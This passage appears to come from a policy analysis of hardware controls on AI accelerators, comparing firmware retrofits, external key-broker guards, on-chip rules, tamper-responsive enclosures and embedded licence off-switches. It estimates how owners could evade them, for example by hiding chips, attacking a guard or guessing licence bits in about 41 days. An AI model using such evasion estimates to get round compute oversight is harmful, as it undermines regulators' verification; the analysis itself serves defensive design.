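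Attestation also can't show what the firmware does. Petrie and Aarne warn that auditors may find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a dedicated guard. Rival states would need access to the source code and a way to confirm that NVIDIA built the signed firmware from it.

### Owners who refuse

An owner can decline the update, keep the old firmware and driver, or hide some accelerators before anyone counts them. The slowdown alone gives them a reason to do so. If each training step takes 13% longer, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators loses as much output as it would if the owner switched off about 1,150 of them.

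Even a small share of missing accelerators matters in a large fleet. Suppose an owner updates 90,000 accelerators and holds back 10,000, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The time they need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

Suppliers and governments could put pressure on owners in several ways. The comparison is inferred from what different owners need.

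| Source of pressure | What a refusing owner loses | Who can ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Free replacement of failed accelerators | Owners with spare parts or an expired warranty |
| Driver support | Bug fixes, faster software and support for new models | Owners whose current software is good enough |
| Inspection | Money or legal permission to operate, if the law provides penalties | Owners of secret sites, and states that refuse inspectors |
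| Conditions of sale | Access to the next generation of accelerators | Owners who can't legally buy it anyway, or who buy from smugglers |

**Warranty replacements** spread the new firmware slowly. If 5% of accelerators fail each year and every replacement arrives with the firmware, only 23% of a resisting owner's fleet will have it after five years.

**Driver support** becomes more important over time, because an owner who refused all new software would miss fixes. For example, NVIDIA's release notes describe a fault in one version of its communication library that slowed some applications by up to 10%. But an old driver keeps working, and an owner planning one large training run may not need newer software.

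Inspection is the most direct method, because inspectors can install the update themselves and count the accelerators. They need a reliable record of who bought each one. For accelerators sold years ago, that record may be incomplete, and an owner can claim that missing units broke or were resold.

**Conditions of sale** are probably the strongest influence on frontier AI companies, which need new accelerators every few years to stay competitive. NVIDIA could refuse to sell Rubin systems to a customer who had not updated its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, or a government could require NVIDIA to refuse. For Rubin itself, NVIDIA could install encrypted-only firmware before delivery, so the buyer would have no update to refuse. Installing it before delivery becomes less useful with every rack that ships without the firmware. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* already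 lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that retrofits may be especially important for countries that are not allowed to buy NVIDIA's newest chips. But a supplier that can't sell to those countries can't pressure owners there by withholding future sales, and it probably provides little warranty service or support there. Their governments would have to agree to the update, most likely as part of a treaty with inspections. Companies that depend on NVIDIA could therefore adopt a retrofit quickly, while the owners that other states most want to constrain could leave their accelerators unchanged.

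## Whether an external guard is still needed

An encrypted-only accelerator can already verify a signature, reject an old message, keep its keys secret and stop when its permission runs out. It could apply the same checks to licences sent directly by a regulator. The guard would then seem to add only cost and another chip for the owner to attack.

### The case against the guard

Suppose a regulator wants to limit a training run to eight accelerators. With key-broker guards, the owner requests the connections, and the guards check the request and issue the keys. Without guards, the regulator signs a list of eight accelerator identities. Each accelerator checks the signature, authenticates the other seven and agrees on keys with them, and it rejects a ninth accelerator that isn't on the list. The accelerators do almost the same work in both cases, but the signed list removes the need for pairing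 certificates, spare guards and inspections for counterfeit guards.

The accelerator also has better information than the guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that on-chip mechanisms have the most direct view of a chip's code and data, while other methods have to infer its behaviour from outside, which leaves room for evasion. A key broker sees which devices request a connection, but the accelerator could count its own operations.

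Nor does the guard make the accelerator harder to attack. An owner who can make the accelerator accept plaintext doesn't need the guard's keys, and an owner who controls the guard doesn't need to attack the accelerator. Suppose the owner has a 20% chance of finding a repeatable attack on the accelerator and a 10% chance of finding one on the guard. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one exists is:

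1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

Without the guard it would be 20%, provided that the accelerator is just as secure once it also runs the rules.

Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues faced a similar choice when they designed a security controller for cloud data centres in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*. The controller protects older accelerators that have no protection of their own, with an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%. In one of the five arrangements they considered, every device has secure boot, attestation and memory isolation, so the devices set up secure channels themselves and don't need the controller. They consider this the most secure and scalable of the first four arrangements, but it excludes older devices, so their final design keeps the controller for those. An attacker with physical access could still bypass the controller by connecting unprotected devices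 directly, so they put a physical barrier around those devices. An encrypted-only accelerator is much more like the devices that don't need a controller.

### Separating enforcement from rules

The best reply is that refusing a link is much simpler than deciding who should have one. The accelerator only has to check a signature, compare an identity and a number, and load or erase a key, and these steps need not change when the law does. El-Hadedy divided WADJET in the same way, with a separate authority to approve jobs. Because the gate is small and fixed, El-Hadedy could prove that its release logic works correctly for every possible input. A similar proof would be far harder for the general-purpose rule software that *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* calls for.

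The rules could become very large. Petrie and colleagues discuss limits on total training computation, checks on training data, and capability tests that a model must undergo during training. They suggest that guards might have to install an update every three months, which would mean 20 updates in five years. If each update had a 2% chance of introducing a flaw that frees the accelerator, the chance of at least one such flaw would be:

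1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

For enforcement code that changed only twice, it would be 4%.

A flaw in the guard's rules is also easier to repair, because the authority can refuse to renew the lease until the owner installs the corrected version. This works as long as the accelerator's own enforcement is intact. If the rules run beside the enforcement code on the accelerator, one flaw might disable both, and the owner would never install the repair.

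However, a designer can separate the two functions on one chip. The accelerator die could contain a small enforcement circuit and a processor for the rules, isolated from each other. Petrie and colleagues recommend developing an open-source guard design that manufacturers could use either as a separate chip or as part of a larger one. Graviton, a research design that El-Hadedy discusses, puts its security controls inside the GPU's command processor, although its developers only emulated that change in software. The case for an external guard therefore depends less on separating the two functions than on who makes the guard and who can change it.

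### What a separate chip changes

A separate guard is easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne point out that it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its maker can publish the design without revealing trade secrets about AI chips. The guard could also run its logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical alterations easier to find. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack their designs.

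An open-source block on the accelerator die would offer some of the same benefits as an external guard, but inspectors would also have to check every connection between that block and the proprietary circuits around it, since one hidden wire could override its decisions. An external guard makes the rules easier to inspect. With a keyed-link scheme, however, inspectors still have to examine the accelerator to confirm that it refuses unauthorized links.

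Somebody other than the chip maker can build the guard. Petrie and Aarne go further and suggest using three guard processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and act on a two-thirds vote. If each manufacturer had a 10% chance of having built in a backdoor, and they acted independently, the chance that at least two had done so would be:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the design required all three to agree, one compromised processor could stop the accelerator.

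But the chip maker can still defeat the scheme alone, because honest guards can't prevent a hidden mode or permissive firmware in the accelerator. A guard from another manufacturer therefore adds a party that everyone has to trust without removing one. It does give the chip maker fewer opportunities to cheat if the enforcement function is in hardware that nobody can change after manufacture. The chip maker would then have to add its backdoor before delivery. If it also supplied the rules, it could add one in any of the 20 updates.

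One guard could serve many types of accelerator if the rules are simple, because a certificate, an expiry time and a limit on cluster size mean the same thing for an NVIDIA GPU and a Google TPU. With five types of accelerator and 20 rule updates, on-chip rules would require the manufacturers to adapt, test and sign 100 versions. With a shared guard, they would add the enforcement function once to each type, and the guard's developers would write 20 updates. The saving shrinks if the rules concern what the accelerator computes, because the guard then has to interpret each manufacturer's programs and data formats. Links such as NVLink and UALink may also need different procedures for loading keys.

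An external guard also lets the parties change the rules without the chip maker's consent. On today's accelerators, any rule in the firmware needs the chip maker's signature. A future accelerator could instead have a rules processor that accepts updates signed by a regulator or by several governments, so this advantage depends on whose key the chip contains, not on where the processor is. An external guard would still be cheaper to replace. If a new rule needed a faster processor, an owner of 10,000 accelerators might spend $5 million on new guards at $500 each, but $300 million on new accelerators at $30,000 each.

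### The enclosure as a substitute for trust in the accelerator

The Interlock design avoids much of this dispute by treating the accelerator as a black box. If every wire out of a tamper-responsive casing passes through the guard, the accelerator doesn't have to refuse anything. Even a hidden plaintext mode would be useless, because the owner can't reach the accelerator's connections. The parties therefore rely on the casing instead of the accelerator's firmware. IFP, a US think tank, describes the Interlock's purpose as robust verification "without needing to trust the rest of the hardware stack".

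As long as the casing holds, keyed links add very little protection against rewiring, but they have other uses. A guard that only issues keys can control NVLink without carrying its traffic. Encrypted-only accelerators would also be useless to a thief who stole them before the factory sealed the casing. And if a technician opened the casing for a supervised repair, the accelerators inside would still not work with an ordinary server.

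A plaintext guard offers no further protection once the owner gets through the casing, but with keyed links the owner still has to make the accelerator accept an unauthorized connection. If the owner instead finds a flaw in the accelerator's enforcement, the casing leaves no free connection through which to exploit it.

These two layers are not fully independent. An owner who has opened the casing can reach the accelerator's power supply and measure its electromagnetic emissions, which makes voltage glitching and key extraction easier. A laboratory that can defeat a tamper sensor in milliseconds probably has the skills to attack the chip too. The casing still forces the attacker to use those skills on every device, unless breaking into one gives access to the rest.

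### Embedded off-switches

Petrie proposes a different way to protect the enforcement function, which is to repeat it thousands of times across the accelerator die. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential piece of the chip's logic, such as an addition or the routing of a data packet. It works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and generates a random number.
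2. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner forwards them to an authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each number.
4. Each block checks its licence against a public key built into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, and the chip's results become useless.

The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, and a whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the total is:

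(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5%

The blocks hold no secret for an owner to extract, since the public key can't be used to sign licences. To bypass the blocks physically, an owner would have to alter thousands of circuits without damaging the logic beside them. If the owner had to alter 5,000 blocks and each alteration succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Petrie adds that the features on current AI chips are smaller than the most common focused ion beam tools can resolve.

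Repetition doesn't help if every block has the same logical flaw or if somebody steals the authority's signing key. Petrie therefore suggests several block designs on each chip and different signing keys for different batches. One design uses no cryptography. Its block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each monthly licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 licences, an observer may know half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the missing bits in a new licence would then take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one per second.

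That estimate seems too high if the owner can request a different set of bits before each guess. Each bit then has a half chance of being known already, and the owner guesses half of the others correctly, so the owner gets each bit right three times in four. The average number of attempts is:

1 ÷ 0.75⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8 million

At two seconds per attempt, this would take about 41 days. The owner would have to do it for every block of this type, though possibly for many at once.

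Embedded off-switches are the most convincing answer to the claim that an accelerator can't protect its own enforcement. But they enforce only the rule that the chip needs a current licence. They don't control what the accelerator computes or which other accelerators it works with, although Petrie suggests that future versions could license specific models or workloads. Until then, the authority needs another source of information about the owner's behaviour, which could be an external guard. The guard would check whether the owner follows the rules, and the authority would renew licences only after a good report. The off-switches would then enforce the rules without any link keys.

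The off-switches also have practical drawbacks. The chip maker has to build them in, and a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kB of random numbers to renew its licences, which is 1 GB a day for 100,000 accelerators that renew daily. If malicious firmware replaced those numbers with stolen data, a 100 GB model could leak from a secret site in 100 days, compared with 171 years if each accelerator sent only one 16-byte number a day.

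### Comparing the four designs

Most of the table is inference, because none of the published proposals compares keyed links with the alternatives. All four designs require trust in whoever sets the rules.

| | Plaintext guard in an enclosure | Keyed links with external guard | On-chip rules | Keyed links plus enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties trusted** | Makers of the guard and the enclosure | Chip maker and guard maker | Chip maker | Guard maker; the chip and the enclosure back each other up |
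| **Physical attack needed** | Open the casing and rewire the board | Attack the accelerator or guard chip | Attack the accelerator; with off-switches, at thousands of points | Open the casing, then attack a chip |
| **Auditability** | Good for the guard; the accelerator can stay closed | Good for the rules; inspectors must also check the accelerator's enforcement | Poor, unless the rules run on an open, isolated block | Same as keyed links, plus the casing |
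| **Updates** | No need for the chip maker | Rules without the chip maker; enforcement only with it | Chip maker signs, unless it builds in another party's key | Same as keyed links |
| **Time to deploy** | 1 to 3 years for existing servers | Unknown for a firmware retrofit; 2 to 5 years for new chips | 2 to 5 years for new chips; simple firmware licences could come sooner | Whichever part takes longer |

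The times come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whose estimate of 2 to 5 years includes replacing older chips. Petrie and Aarne give a longer estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one for on-chip mechanisms totalling 5.5 to 8 years. The estimate of 1 to 3 years for an enclosure may also be optimistic, since IFP proposes a three-year, $30 million programme just to reach a mature prototype.

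A rough calculation shows how the designs rank against an owner who attacks honestly made hardware. It uses the earlier chances of 20% for a successful attack on the accelerator and 10% for one on the guard, and assumes 30% for the enclosure:

| Design | Fails if the owner defeats | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext guard in an enclosure | Guard or enclosure | 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37% |
| Keyed links with external guard | Guard or accelerator | 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% |
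| On-chip rules | Accelerator | 20% |
| Keyed links plus enclosure | Guard, or both accelerator and enclosure | 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 15% |

On-chip rules beat keyed links with an external guard only if adding the rules doesn't raise the accelerator's own chance of failure above 28%. That is plausible for a simple licence check but doubtful for rules that change every three months. The advantage of combining keyed links with an enclosure depends on the two layers failing separately. If every owner who could defeat the accelerator could also open the enclosure, the chance of failure would return to 28%.

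By the same arithmetic, on-chip rules inside an enclosure would fail only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). The accelerator's chance of failure would have to rise from 20% to about 51% before the guard became worthwhile on these grounds. The guard's main value is therefore that parties who don't trust the chip maker can write, inspect and change the rules themselves.

A guard adds this value only if it has rules it can apply locally. Petrie and colleagues doubt that devices can check many of the rules governments would want, because malicious intent isn't visible in a computation and many safety properties still lack precise enough definitions. If people outside the data centre have to make those judgements, the guard mostly delivers their decisions, which the accelerator could receive as a signed licence without a guard.

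The need for an external guard depends even more on the parties' relationship with the chip maker. A domestic regulator that trusts the chip maker, and needs only expiring licences or a limit on cluster size, could do without one. Rival states would have better reasons to want a guard, but it wouldn't protect them from a chip maker that cheats for its own government. An enclosure would still block the use of a hidden plaintext mode, so for these states keyed links are a useful second layer but a poor replacement for the enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also prefers an enclosed guard for high-assurance uses and would adapt existing performance counters for cooperative domestic ones, though it warns that an enclosed guard creates a single point of failure. None of the four designs would stop a state that can make its own chips from building new accelerators without these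 controls.
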